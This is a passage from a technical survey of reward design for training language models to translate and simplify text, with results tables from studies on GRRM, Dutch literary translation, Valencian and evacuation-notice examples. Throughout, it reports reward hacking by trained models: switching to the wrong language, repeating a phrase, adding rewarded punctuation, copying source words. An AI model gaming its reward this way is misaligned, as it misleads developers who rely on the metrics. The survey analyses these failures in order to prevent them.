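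ranking accuracy = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs in the group

A tie counts as correct only if the two translations are really tied, so a judge that gives everything full marks does badly.

Comparing candidates helped even without special training. On tests outside GRRM's training data, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70% when it saw them together. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, where the task was to rank an expert's translation above a weaker model's, its accuracy rose from 51% to 89%. GRRM, which is far smaller, reached 64% on average and 74% on the difficult set, compared with 60% and 47% for CometKiwi.

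The researchers then trained the same Qwen model with different rewards. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the translations out of 100 using a reference translation.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Model trained on pairs of translations | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
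| Judge scoring separately | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With the separate judge as the reward, the model drifted into English when asked for another language. The reward model trained on pairs, which also scores each translation individually, led to the same error, though its average ratings fell much less. The first column doesn't show this error because English is the right answer there. A developer who tested only translation into English would have ranked the separate judge second.

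GRRM and the separate judge started from the same Qwen model and both learned from Gemini's ratings of Chinese–English translations, so a plausible reason for the difference is that GRRM scores the candidates together. An English output presumably stands out when the other candidates are in German. If all the candidates were in English, comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM can give a high score to the best of several bad translations, although GRPO would reinforce that translation anyway. The extra computation matters more, since GRRM has to write out a comparison for every group, whereas BLEURT and CometKiwi only compute a number.

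The results also depend on the evaluator. GRRM was trained on a language model's preferences, and a language model also evaluated it. When BLEURT was the evaluator, the model trained on BLEURT scored higher than the one trained on GRRM in all three columns. The comparison included no human ratings.

### Blind spots and failures by metric

Only Ichihara and colleagues combined a fidelity metric with a readability score. TranslateGemma's reward was similar, but it measured naturalness rather than readability and used five scores, so its success can't be attributed to any one of them.

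| Fidelity score | Blind spot | Failure when used as a reward | Failure alongside a readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | Some sentences score well against any reference | One hotel review for many sources (Yan and colleagues) | English instead of Japanese (Ichihara and colleagues) |
| COMET with a reference | Wrong numbers and names; copied source text | Possibly vague paraphrases and copied words (Ye and colleagues) | No known result |
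| QE metrics (CometKiwi, MetricX) | The requested language | Wrong-language output with MetricX (Liu and colleagues) | No known result |
| BARTScore | Repetition of easily predicted words | "Mallorca!" repeated (Yan and colleagues) | No known result |
| BLEU | Correct paraphrases; how serious an error is | Literal style and lower scores on learned metrics (Feng and colleagues) | No known result |
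| chrF | Correct paraphrases | No known result when used alone | No known result |
| Judge scoring separately | Small differences; plausible mistranslations | English instead of other languages (Yang and colleagues) | No known result |
| Judge comparing candidates (GRRM) | Groups in which every translation is bad | None reported (Yang and colleagues) | No known result |

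## Must a more readable or natural translation be less faithful?

Many sentences have a translation that is both faithful and natural, but some require a choice between the two. In the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", the ending -in shows that the teacher is a woman. An English speaker would say "My teacher is nice", which loses that detail, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

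Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) use this example in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* to illustrate a mathematical argument that almost no system can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. If they are right, a lower fidelity score after training for naturalness doesn't prove reward hacking, because some of the loss may be unavoidable.

### What the mathematics shows

Their definition of accuracy is broad enough to include BLEU, COMET and QE metrics such as CometKiwi. It starts from a function Δ that measures how far a translation strays from the meaning of the source, a reference translation or both. Accuracy is the negative of its average over source texts x, human translations yʳ and the system's outputs yᶜ:

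Accuracy = −average of Δ(x, yʳ, yᶜ)

Naturalness belongs to a system as a whole, not to single sentences. Suppose a system translates a huge random sample of texts into Dutch, and someone pools all the results. The system is perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell this pool from a collection of texts written in Dutch. Here Q is the distribution of the pooled outputs, R is the distribution of the texts chosen as the standard, and D is a distance that equals zero only when the two are the same:

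Naturalness = −D(Q, R)

This comparison doesn't use the source texts, so a system that ignored its input and printed random sentences from the Dutch collection would count as perfectly natural, though its output would be useless as translation.

The researchers then define A(N), the best accuracy any system can reach while its naturalness is at least N. Their main theorem describes the shape of this curve, which shows the best attainable combinations of accuracy and naturalness.

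First, A(N) never increases as N increases. Requiring more naturalness can only rule systems out, so the most accurate remaining system can't be more accurate than the best one before.

Second, if D is convex, as many common distance measures are, the curve is concave, so each equal step up in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the step before. The proof mixes two systems. Suppose the best system with a naturalness of −4 has an accuracy of 90, and the best with −2 has an accuracy of 70. A third system that picks one of the two by coin flip for each text would have an accuracy of 80 and a naturalness of at least −3. The best system at −3 must therefore have an accuracy of at least 80.

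Neither part shows that accuracy and naturalness conflict, because a flat line also never rises and is concave. The case for a conflict rests on a separate argument. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if its pooled outputs match R exactly. Flamich and colleagues hold that R shouldn't depend on the source language, because otherwise "natural Dutch" would mean different things in translations from English and from Japanese. If R is independent of the source language, an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence.

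A developer could instead use human translations as the standard. A second theorem shows that, as long as some texts have more than one possible translation, no accuracy metric can reliably make the most accurate system match human translators. If a metric did this, and kept doing so after small changes in the data, only a system that varies its translations as people do could have the highest accuracy. But accuracy is an average over a system's translations, so it is highest only when every translation is among the best. A system that always chose the same one of those translations would be just as accurate.

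This second result shows only that optimising accuracy doesn't guarantee naturalness, since the varied system in the proof has both. The argument for a real conflict therefore depends on choosing R independently, and it doesn't establish how large the conflict is. The researchers expect it to be mild when translating between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and stronger between German and Japanese.

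### The evidence from WMT24

Nobody can search through every possible translation system, so Flamich and colleagues approximated the curve. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT24 test set. They measured accuracy with chrF or COMET, and naturalness by the probability a small language model assigned to the text. They then picked the best candidate for each sentence under many weightings of the two scores.

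The resulting curve falls and bends downwards, as the theorem predicts, but choosing the highest weighted sum from a fixed set of candidates always produces a curve of this shape. The experiment does show that, for at least some sentences, the candidate that is best on one score is not the best on the other, so the curve is more than a single point.

Probability is also a rough measure of naturalness. A system that kept writing one very predictable sentence, like the model that repeated "Mallorca!", could score well even though its output as a whole would look nothing like real German.

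The researchers also compared the systems that entered the competition, using errors marked by human raters. They counted omissions and mistranslations as accuracy errors, and bad grammar and awkward style as fluency errors. Accuracy and fluency improved together among the weaker systems, but among the best, systems that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. This pattern is partly automatic too, because if no system in a group beats another on both measures, a better score on one always comes with a worse score on the other.

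The entry from the company Unbabel is more informative. Flamich and colleagues describe it as clearly optimised for COMET. It led on the automatic metrics, but human raters judged other systems better. Its accuracy was strong but its fluency suffered, as one would expect if it had been pushed too far towards the accuracy end of the curve. But it is only one system, and it differed from its competitors in other ways.

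### A choice on the frontier, or a failure below it

A model below the frontier can improve on both measures at once. Sarashina did so in the Japanese experiments when the two scores had equal influence. Google's translation models, whose reward included naturalness, may be another example. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the error scores professional translators gave fell from 2.5 to 1.8 for English to Italian and from 4.7 to 3.1 for English to Marathi.

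Google's naturalness rater may have contributed in two ways. It marked particular words, so training could penalise those words rather than the whole translation. It also did not penalise awkwardness that came from the source, so training gave the model less incentive to polish a clumsy original.

On the frontier, developers can choose how to balance accuracy and naturalness. Flamich and colleagues suggest favouring accuracy for legal and scientific documents and allowing a more natural flow in literature. If the curve is concave, a developer who starts from the most accurate system gives up the least accuracy for the first gains in naturalness.

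Llama's English answers to requests for Japanese do badly on both accuracy and naturalness. They don't convey the source in Japanese, and they make the model's pooled output easy to tell from Japanese text. They therefore lie far below the frontier and don't trade one quality for the other. The German hotel review is also far below the frontier, since collections of real German text don't repeat one garbled sentence hundreds of times.

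A plot of automatic scores can hide this difference. The theorem's reasoning also applies to a readability score averaged over all outputs, so there is also a frontier between jReadability and BLEURT. An English answer with a readability of 0.99 may lie on that measured frontier, because few Japanese sentences score so high. A model can therefore move along the measured frontier and appear to trade some fidelity for readability while falling far below the real frontier.

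### Dutch novels and a classifier of human writing

In *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to translate English novels into Dutch using separate rewards for content and naturalness. COMET supplied the content reward. The naturalness reward came from a classifier, a neural network that estimates which of two groups a text belongs to. The researchers built three classifiers: one to separate human translations from machine translations, one to separate original Dutch writing from machine translations, and one to separate original Dutch writing from human translations.

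A COMET score below 0.85 or a classifier score below 0.5 counted as zero. The total reward was the harmonic mean of the two scores, or zero if either was zero:

Reward = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ classifier score + 1 ÷ COMET score)

A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. A translation that scores 0.90 on COMET and 0.60 from the classifier gets a combined score of 0.72. One with 0.84 on COMET gets no reward, however natural it looks. During this training, the model also continued to learn from human translations through a supervised loss, which kept it from drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

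The test set contained 31 novels, including *Ulysses* and a Harry Potter book. The researchers measured how varied the vocabulary was with MTLD, the average length of a stretch of text before its share of different words drops below a set level. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Method | MTLD | MetricX | Classified as human rather than machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 96.0 | not reported | 69.3% |
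| Model before reward training | 90.4 | 2.66 | 18.9% |
| COMET alone | 90.9 | 2.64 | 19.1% |
| COMET, human vs. machine classifier | 93.3 | 2.63 | 33.4% |
| COMET, original vs. machine classifier | 91.8 | 2.75 | 33.3% |
| COMET, original vs. human classifier | 91.0 | 2.83 | 24.0% |
| Labelling original Dutch in the training data | 96.8 | 3.05 | 43.2% |
| Choosing among candidates with a classifier | 104.3 | 4.86 | 52.9% |

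The best model's translations used a more varied vocabulary, with no measurable loss of content. Most of the gain came from the classifier, since training on COMET alone barely changed MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity. The two classifiers that favoured original Dutch slightly lowered translation quality. Lai and colleagues suspect a mismatch between that preference and the model's training data, in which the Dutch text consisted of translations.

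The last two rows show earlier methods, which gained more variety but lost more accuracy. Choosing among candidates produced more varied vocabulary than the human translators used, so a higher MTLD doesn't always mean more natural writing.

For example, the original model translated "community hikes" in George Orwell's *1984* as rural offices. The best trained model wrote *gemeenschapshikes*, which is clearly more faithful, but it is half English and a Dutch novelist would be unlikely to use it. The human translator chose *groepsuitstapjes*, or group outings.

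Removing the supervised loss had a much larger effect. This table shows how often each classifier assigned the texts to the group it was meant to favour, along with the MetricX score after training.

| Groups the classifier separated | Before reward training | After training without supervised loss | Human translations | MetricX after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Dutch and human translation | 28.1% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 3.59 |
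| Human and machine translation | 18.9% | 52.2% | 69.3% | 3.06 |
| Original Dutch and machine translation | 17.6% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 3.19 |

In the first and last rows, the model's output passed as original Dutch more often than the human translations did. The models had probably learned to produce features that the classifiers associate with human writing but that don't make a text more natural, rather than to write more natural Dutch than professionals. The translations became less accurate, and the share of distinct words fell from 0.150 to between 0.121 and 0.139. Most other measures of variety also got worse, though MTLD rose in two of the three models.

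The reward also needs the content score, COMET. When the researchers kept the supervised loss but rewarded output only for resembling original Dutch rather than human translation, MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, fell from 90.4 to 26.8. The text must have become far more repetitive, yet MetricX, an error score, rose only from 2.66 to 2.75. Adding COMET to the reward brought MTLD back to 91.0.

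Lai and colleagues noticed one exploit. Some training texts contained repeated punctuation marks, and the models learned to add such marks because they increased the reward. For example, a sentence about a man photographing abandoned things ended in a row of punctuation marks. The researchers deleted the repeated marks from the finished translations, which made the text cleaner, but training still rewarded adding them.

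The study had no large-scale human evaluation, so it doesn't show whether readers would prefer the new translations. It also measured naturalness mainly by variety of vocabulary. Natural literary Dutch uses many uncommon words, whereas a text for learners should use few. Training a model for naturalness can therefore make its translations harder to read, so it is sometimes necessary to choose between the two goals.

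Naturalness can also come from better training examples. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 polish the human reference translations before training a model on them. The model's translations became more natural, as measured by how well a language model could predict them. Training on GPT-4's own translations did not have this effect.

### Natural for which readers?

The developer chooses R in the theorem, and the wrong choice can make a naturalness reward harmful. Guerrero Castelló (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small TranslateGemma model to translate Spanish news into Valencian, the variety of Catalan used in the Valencian Community of Spain. Valencian differs from the standard Catalan of Catalonia in many common words, such as *hui* instead of *avui* for "today"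 and *xicotet* instead of *petit* for "small".

The model first learned from 50,000 Spanish sentences with Valencian translations. It then went through GRPO with this reward, in which the classifier estimates the probability that a human wrote the translation:

Reward = 0.7 × chrF ÷ 100 + 0.3 × classifier probability

The classifier had been trained only on standard Catalan. Guerrero Castelló measured how often the model chose the Valencian word in 35 word pairs.

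| Training | Valencian forms | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 69.02 | 0.906 |
| Translated examples | 41.0% | 83.16 | 0.934 |
| Examples, then GRPO with the classifier | 15.9% | 81.65 | 0.926 |
| Examples, then GRPO without the classifier | 36.2% | 84.68 | 0.936 |

GRPO with the classifier undid most of what the model had learned about Valencian. Before this stage, the model always wrote *seua* for "his" or "her" in the test sentences that allowed a choice. Afterwards, it did so only 45% of the time and otherwise used the standard Catalan *seva*. chrF and COMET fell only slightly, so a developer watching those metrics could easily have missed the change.

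The formula shows how this can happen. If changing one letter, from *seua* to *seva*, lowers chrF by one point, the reward falls by 0.007. When the classifier has its full weight, its probability needs to rise by only about 0.023 to make up for that.

Guerrero Castelló attributes the loss to the classifier's standard Catalan training data, which is plausible but not certain. The classifier was right only 74.7% of the time on its own validation set, compared with about 50% for guessing, so it also added a lot of noise. The run without the classifier used 10,000 training sentences instead of 5,000, lasted twice as long and used a different reward that combined chrF, COMET, variety of vocabulary and a penalty for copying the source. Even that run lowered the share of Valencian forms by almost five percentage points.

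A run on chrF alone would have been a better comparison. The experiment nearly contained one, because the classifier had no weight in the first 50 of the 80 steps that produced the final model. Measuring the Valencian forms at step 50 would have shown how much of their loss came before the classifier had any influence.

This failure is harder to notice than an English answer to a request for Japanese, because the translations kept the original meaning. A reader in Barcelona might find them natural, but for a Valencian reader they defeated the purpose of the training.

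### What may a simplification leave out?

The question is easier to study in simplification within one language, because translation errors can't affect the results. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite Wikipedia articles for language learners in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Three rewards measured the share of words at or below the learner's level, whether the meaning was preserved, and how coherent the text was, as judged by a larger language model.

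The meaning reward relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Each original sentence scores 1 if it and its simplified version entail each other, 0.5 if only one entails the other, and 0 if neither does. The researchers removed one reward at a time:

| Rewards | Suitable vocabulary | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
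| All three | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without meaning | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without coherence | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Removing the meaning reward raised the vocabulary score by another 8 points and lowered the meaning score by 27.9 points, while the coherence score did not change. A text can lose much of its content and still read just as smoothly, so fluency is a poor measure of how much is missing.

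The model trained with all three rewards did better than the starting model on both vocabulary and meaning, so simpler words didn't require a loss of meaning here. However, the researchers evaluated the model with the same entailment measure they had used to train it, and no human readers checked the results.

Very strict vocabulary limits can still force a loss of meaning. At the easiest English level, the model rewrote a biography of the astronaut Judith Resnik to say that she "worked for NASA" and died in the "Space Shuttle Challenger problem". A beginner may understand "problem" more easily than "disaster", but the word gives little idea of what happened.

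Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *Translate or Simplify First*, studied combined translation and simplification between English and French. They prompted existing language models rather than training models on a reward. They gave the models a single instruction to simplify the text in the other language, or told them to translate first and then simplify, or to simplify first and then translate. The two-step versions used either one prompt or two.

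GPT-3.5 lost the least information when told to translate and simplify in one direct instruction. Five students who were native French speakers rated its outputs for lost information on a scale from 1 (least) to 5 (most). The direct outputs averaged between 1.02 and 1.20, depending on the texts, while those from the two-step methods reached 1.74. But the direct outputs were also rated the least simple. Across five models and five collections of texts, one of the translate-first methods had the best Flesch readability score in 23 of 25 cases. On one set of medical texts, GPT-4o-mini averaged 29.7 words per sentence with the direct instruction and 22.1 when it translated first and then simplified within the same prompt.

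No model had learned to exploit these Flesch scores, so they are more trustworthy than they would be as a training reward. The results therefore look like an ordinary tradeoff, in which shorter, easier sentences lose some detail. But the students often disagreed, especially about how simple a text was.

In a separate check of 500 outputs, however, the direct instruction produced 23 errors, more than any other method, and the two translate-first methods produced 6 and 8. In 14 of the 23 errors, the output added unsupported information. The researchers compared these outputs with reference simplifications rather than only with the source, so they may have counted as unsupported some details that the source contained but the reference left out.

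Other errors were unambiguous. In one medical text, the output from the direct instruction changed pneumonia to a urinary tract infection. Dahan and colleagues warn that reversals of meaning like this barely affect BLEU or BERTScore. So the number of details a translation keeps is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use.

### A test for a single translation

These cases suggest a practical test. Before looking at any output, the developer should write down who will read the translation, what they will use it for and which facts they need. The test then has four questions:

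1. Is the output in the requested language and variety?
2. Does the source support everything in it?
3. Does it contain every fact on the list?
4. If it fails any of these, does the training reward still score it above a version that passes?

An output that fails any of the first three questions is a bad translation. Otherwise, it is a legitimate simplification, even if a fidelity metric scores it lower. The fourth question separates reward hacking from ordinary error because it shows whether training would favour the failure.

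Suppose a literal translation of a Japanese notice reads "Residents are respectfully requested to evacuate the area before seven this evening". The readers are foreign residents, who need to know what to do and by when. The Flesch formula gives these scores:

| Translation | Flesch score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Residents are respectfully requested to evacuate the area before seven this evening. | 4 | Passes, but hard to read |
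| Please leave the area before seven this evening. | 61 | Passes |
| Please leave the area. | 76 | Omits the deadline |
| Please go to the school. | 117 | Invents an instruction |

Most of the improvement comes from plainer words, and the reader loses nothing by them. Dropping the deadline adds another 15 points, and inventing an instruction adds far more. A reward based only on this formula would favour both failures. If the reward also contains a fidelity score, the comparison should use the total reward.

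Entailment could help automate the second and third questions if the developer checks each direction separately. If the source doesn't entail the output, the output has added or changed something, and if the output doesn't entail the source, something is missing. The scoring rule used by Jeong and colleagues gives 0.5 in both cases, so a harmless omission can get the same score as an invented instruction. A person still has to list the necessary facts, because an entailment model would flag the missing "respectfully" as readily as the missing deadline.

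What a translation must preserve depends on the reader. "My teacher is nice" is adequate for most purposes but fails if the reader has to work out which of two teachers the writer means. Japanese honorifics, which show the social relation between speakers, are harder to judge. Flamich and colleagues point out that conveying them fully in English would require unnatural paraphrases. A tourist reading a menu can do without them, but a reader of a novel may need them to understand why a character has taken offence.

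## Which remedies work, and what does each leave open?

The simplest remedy for wrong-language output is to detect it and penalise it. Ichihara and colleagues tried this with Llama on the Chinese task. They gave any output that langdetect identified as another language a TRank score of 10, far worse than the usual scores of around −2.

| Training | Wrong language, no penalty | Wrong language, with penalty | Comparisons won, no penalty | Comparisons won, with penalty |
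|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The penalty helped GRPO about as much as normalising each score did. GRPO with the penalty won 71.5% of comparisons, and MO-GRPO, which normalises each score, won 71.7% without it. Using both remedies raised the win rate to 74.0%, but with 997 test passages, that increase could be due to chance.

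BLEURT also rose slightly with the penalty, from 0.69 before training to 0.70 after GRPO, although the imbalance between the two scores on Chinese outputs was unchanged. In this experiment, the imbalance did serious damage only while the model had an easy exploit. The experiment covered one model and one language pair, so it doesn't show that balancing the scores is unnecessary.

The penalty may also preserve more of the readability gain. The reported TRank averages include the penalties, but the language figures allow a rough correction. If every flagged output scored exactly 10, the remaining outputs averaged about −1.8 before training, −2.6 after GRPO and −2.3 after MO-GRPO. On this estimate, GRPO with the penalty made the Chinese easier to read than MO-GRPO did, but its BLEURT score was 0.01 lower.

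A developer can only write such a penalty for a failure they already know about. Normalising doesn't require that knowledge, but it works only if the fidelity score falls when the failure occurs. The penalty would also probably miss the pronunciation guides and English notes that Sarashina added to its Japanese, because a language identifier that labels the whole text may still label it Japanese. The researchers did not test the penalty on that task.

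Langdetect also wrongly flagged about 15% of the human reference translations. If it wrongly flags one of eight good translations in a group, GRPO strongly penalises that one and favours the other seven almost regardless of their quality.

### A check based on script

Chinese and Tibetan use different scripts, so a program can tell them apart by looking at the characters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used such a check when they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on Tibetan–Chinese translation with GRPO:

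Reward = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × language consistency

Similarity measures how close the output is in meaning to a reference translation, according to a neural network. Consistency is 1 if the output keeps to the right language and 0 if it mixes languages. The researchers compared several rewards by the similarity of the resulting translations:

| Reward | Similarity |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.559 |
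| Similarity and consistency | 0.716 |
| BLEU and consistency | 0.638 |
| BLEU, similarity and consistency | 0.618 |
| BLEU and similarity | 0.231 |

Without the consistency reward, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, and similarity fell to less than half its starting level. This is odd because similarity was part of the reward, so it should have risen if the model had simply learned to exploit that score. The researchers don't explain the fall, and they did not test similarity as the only reward. The table shows that the consistency reward mattered a great deal, but not exactly what it prevented.

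They describe the check as a hard constraint, but it is one term in a sum. A mixed-language output with a perfect similarity reward earns 1.5, more than the 1.45 earned by an output in the right language with a similarity reward of 0.3. Checking the script also can't distinguish languages that share an alphabet, such as Spanish and Catalan.

### Rewarding coverage of the source

Even a perfect language check does nothing about omitted or invented content. Liu and colleagues therefore added a score for how many words of the source and the translation correspond. Their full reward for a source x and an output y is:

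r(x, y) = −25 if y is in the wrong language

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1(x, y) otherwise

Wrong-language output always gets the lowest possible reward, which is −25 because MetricX runs from −25 to 0. This is stricter than adding a consistency term, because no gain on another score can make up for the wrong language.

To calculate F1, a program called a word aligner looks for pairs of words, one from each text, that have similar meanings in context. It represents each word as a list of numbers, using a multilingual model, and keeps a pair only if the match holds in both directions. With a pairs, m source words and n output words:

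Precision = a ÷ n

Recall = a ÷ m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2a ÷ (m + n)

Invented words lower precision, and omitted words lower recall. Suppose a source and its translation have 20 words each and the aligner finds 16 pairs. F1 is 0.80, which adds 16 points to the reward. Dropping a five-word phrase that contained four of the pairs would lower this to 13.7 points, and adding five invented words instead would lower it to 14.2. MetricX would have to rise by about two points to offset either change.

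This table shows the results for LLaMAX when translating out of the main test languages. The xCOMET scores count wrong-language output as zero.

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 79 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 | 65 |
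| Human references | – | – | 62 |

The language check prevented the collapse but left spBLEU below its starting level. Adding word alignment raised spBLEU by almost six points and brought the average output length close to that of the references. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU in the third row to added content. Added content can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's outputs were even longer and had a higher spBLEU.

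The researchers also varied the weight on word alignment. These scores are averages on a separate validation set, and MetricX scores closer to zero are better.

| Weight | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

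A weight of only 5 gave most of the spBLEU gain and the best xCOMET score. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than the learned metrics, whose scores the training might have inflated. That is reasonable, but the choice favours translations whose wording matches a reference. The sudden drop at 25 suggests that too much pressure to match words can itself damage translation, though the researchers don't investigate the cause.

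Native speakers compared the fully trained LLaMAX with the original. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and rated the two equal in 34%. For English to Kannada, they preferred it in 51% and rated them equal in 39%. The reward as a whole therefore produced a real improvement in these two directions. The raters did not compare versions with and without word alignment, so their ratings don't show how much word alignment contributed. The method helped other models less. Average spBLEU rose by 2.2 points for LLaMAX, 1.0 for a small TranslateGemma model and 0.5 for Qwen3.

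### Copied words and missing politeness

Word alignment created a new exploit, which is to copy source words instead of translating them. A copied word matches the original almost perfectly, so the aligner pairs them easily, but a real translation of a rare word may not match as well. In the sentence about dinosaur feathers, for example, leaving "rachis" in English could earn more credit than an uncertain attempt at the Polish term.

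The language check did not reliably stop this copying. Liu and colleagues used GlotLID, which recognises more than 1,600 languages, but in early experiments it performed poorly on translations that mixed in words from another language. A Polish sentence with one English word, for example, is still mostly Polish. They added a second tool, MaskLID, which finds the passages in another language and hides them before the aligner counts word pairs, so copied words earn no credit.

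Some words should stay as they are, such as the drug name ZMapp in one of the test sentences. If MaskLID hides these too, a correct translation loses credit. The researchers don't report how often this happened or how the model performed without MaskLID. After training, GlotLID classified 4.44% of outputs as being in the wrong language. GlotLID had also supplied the penalty, so an independent identifier would give a more trustworthy figure.

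Word alignment also conflicts with simplification. Suppose the Japanese evacuation notice has 12 words, and every word of each English version below has a match.

| Translation | F1 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Residents are respectfully requested to evacuate the area before seven this evening. | 1.00 | 20 |
| Please leave the area before seven this evening. | 0.80 | 16 |
| Please leave the area. | 0.50 | 10 |

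The plain version loses four points although it keeps everything the reader needs. Leaving out the deadline lowers the score by another six, so the check does discourage the dangerous omission. But it counts the deadline only as four missing words, like any other four. A developer who combined the check with a readability score would need a weight that allows the plain wording but prevents the omission of the deadline, and the right weight would vary from sentence to sentence.

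### Changing how the scores combine

Another approach keeps the readability and fidelity scores but changes the rule that combines them. Llama's English answer about working from home scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. This table shows how four rules combine those scores.

| Rule | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.56 | 1.09 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.72 | 0.51 |
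| Sum, or zero if BLEURT is below 0.60 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Harmonic mean, with BLEURT rescaled from 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The English output still scores higher under the harmonic mean, which is meant to stop one high score from hiding a low one. The two outputs are about equally unbalanced, with the higher score in each about 1.7 times the lower, so the penalty for imbalance affects both similarly. The harmonic mean is stricter than the sum, since the English would have lost with a BLEURT score below 0.34 rather than below 0.10, but BLEURT overrated it so much that its score was well above both thresholds.

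A threshold of 0.60 gives the right answer in this case, but Llama's average BLEURT score after GRPO was 0.60, so many other English answers might pass. The threshold would also reject ordinary translations. If BLEURT scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Ichihara and colleagues report, about 27% of the untrained Llama's outputs would fall below 0.60 and about half below 0.65. Many of those would be usable Japanese. If all eight outputs in a group fell below the threshold, they would all get zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

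The last rule uses a step from Zhang, Liu and colleagues. They count any similarity score s up to a threshold τ as zero and stretch the remaining range:

Rescaled score = (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

With τ at 0.55, the English answer's BLEURT becomes 0.04 and the Japanese translation's becomes 0.31. The harmonic mean then clearly favours the Japanese, while a sum of the rescaled scores would still favour the English, by 1.03 to 0.71. So the harmonic mean can work, but only if a fidelity score near zero means a worthless translation, which isn't true of BLEURT's raw scores.

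Lai and colleagues used a harmonic mean with thresholds for Dutch novels, and it worked well. But they also continued supervised training throughout, so we can't attribute the result to the rule alone.

Thresholds have worked in live speech translation too, where the second goal is a short delay rather than readability. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) uses a target quality threshold when combining the two goals, and reports a better balance of quality and delay than three alternatives. A fixed penalty is simpler for clear failures. *PEGRL* (2026) gives a total reward of −1 to any output that repeats itself excessively or fails to end, whatever its other scores.

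### What an anchor can hold

Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. The KL penalty does this, but at a weight of 0.04 it did not prevent the switch to other languages in the Chinese experiment.

The smallest KL penalty for a rise in wrong-language output from 14.7% to 68.7% is:

0.04 × [0.687 × ln(0.687 ÷ 0.147) + 0.313 × ln(0.313 ÷ 0.853)] ≈ 0.03

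Meanwhile, the summed reward rose by 0.47, about sixteen times as much, though GRPO divides by the group's spread, which changes this comparison somewhat. Cancelling the gain would have required a penalty weight of about 0.63, and a penalty that strong would also hinder useful changes.

The KL penalty was low because the starting model already answered in the wrong language one time in seven. The penalty measures distance from the old behaviour, good or bad, so it discourages new kinds of failure more strongly than an increase in existing ones. This makes it a poor defence against wrong-language output in such a model.

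A supervised loss instead trains the model towards human translations, which directly discourages it from beginning a Japanese translation in English. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that mixing this loss into reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.16 to 0.32 points in three translation directions. The benefit was much larger in the work on Dutch novels, where models trained without the supervised loss became less accurate and mostly less varied.

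But a supervised loss can't prevent an exploit that appears in its training examples. The Dutch models learned their rows of punctuation marks from training texts, and the German hotel review probably had a similar origin. The loss also needs parallel text, which developers lack for many languages.

When there are no human translations, the reward can select examples for the model to imitate. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from LLaMAX, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model on the selected translations. Average spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 18.82, about 70% of the gain from GRPO with the same reward. A single round of selection gives errors less chance to compound, but it still selects bad translations that the reward overrates.

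Training by imitation on a narrow set of examples can improve translation more than reinforcement learning does, but it can also damage other abilities more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained one model on all of their Tibetan–Chinese data by imitation and another mostly by reinforcement learning. In comparisons scored by a language model, the imitation model's translations won 59.2% of the time and the other model's won 33.5%. But the imitation model scored 41.8 on a Chinese reading test, while the other scored 47.0.

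### Retraining the reward model

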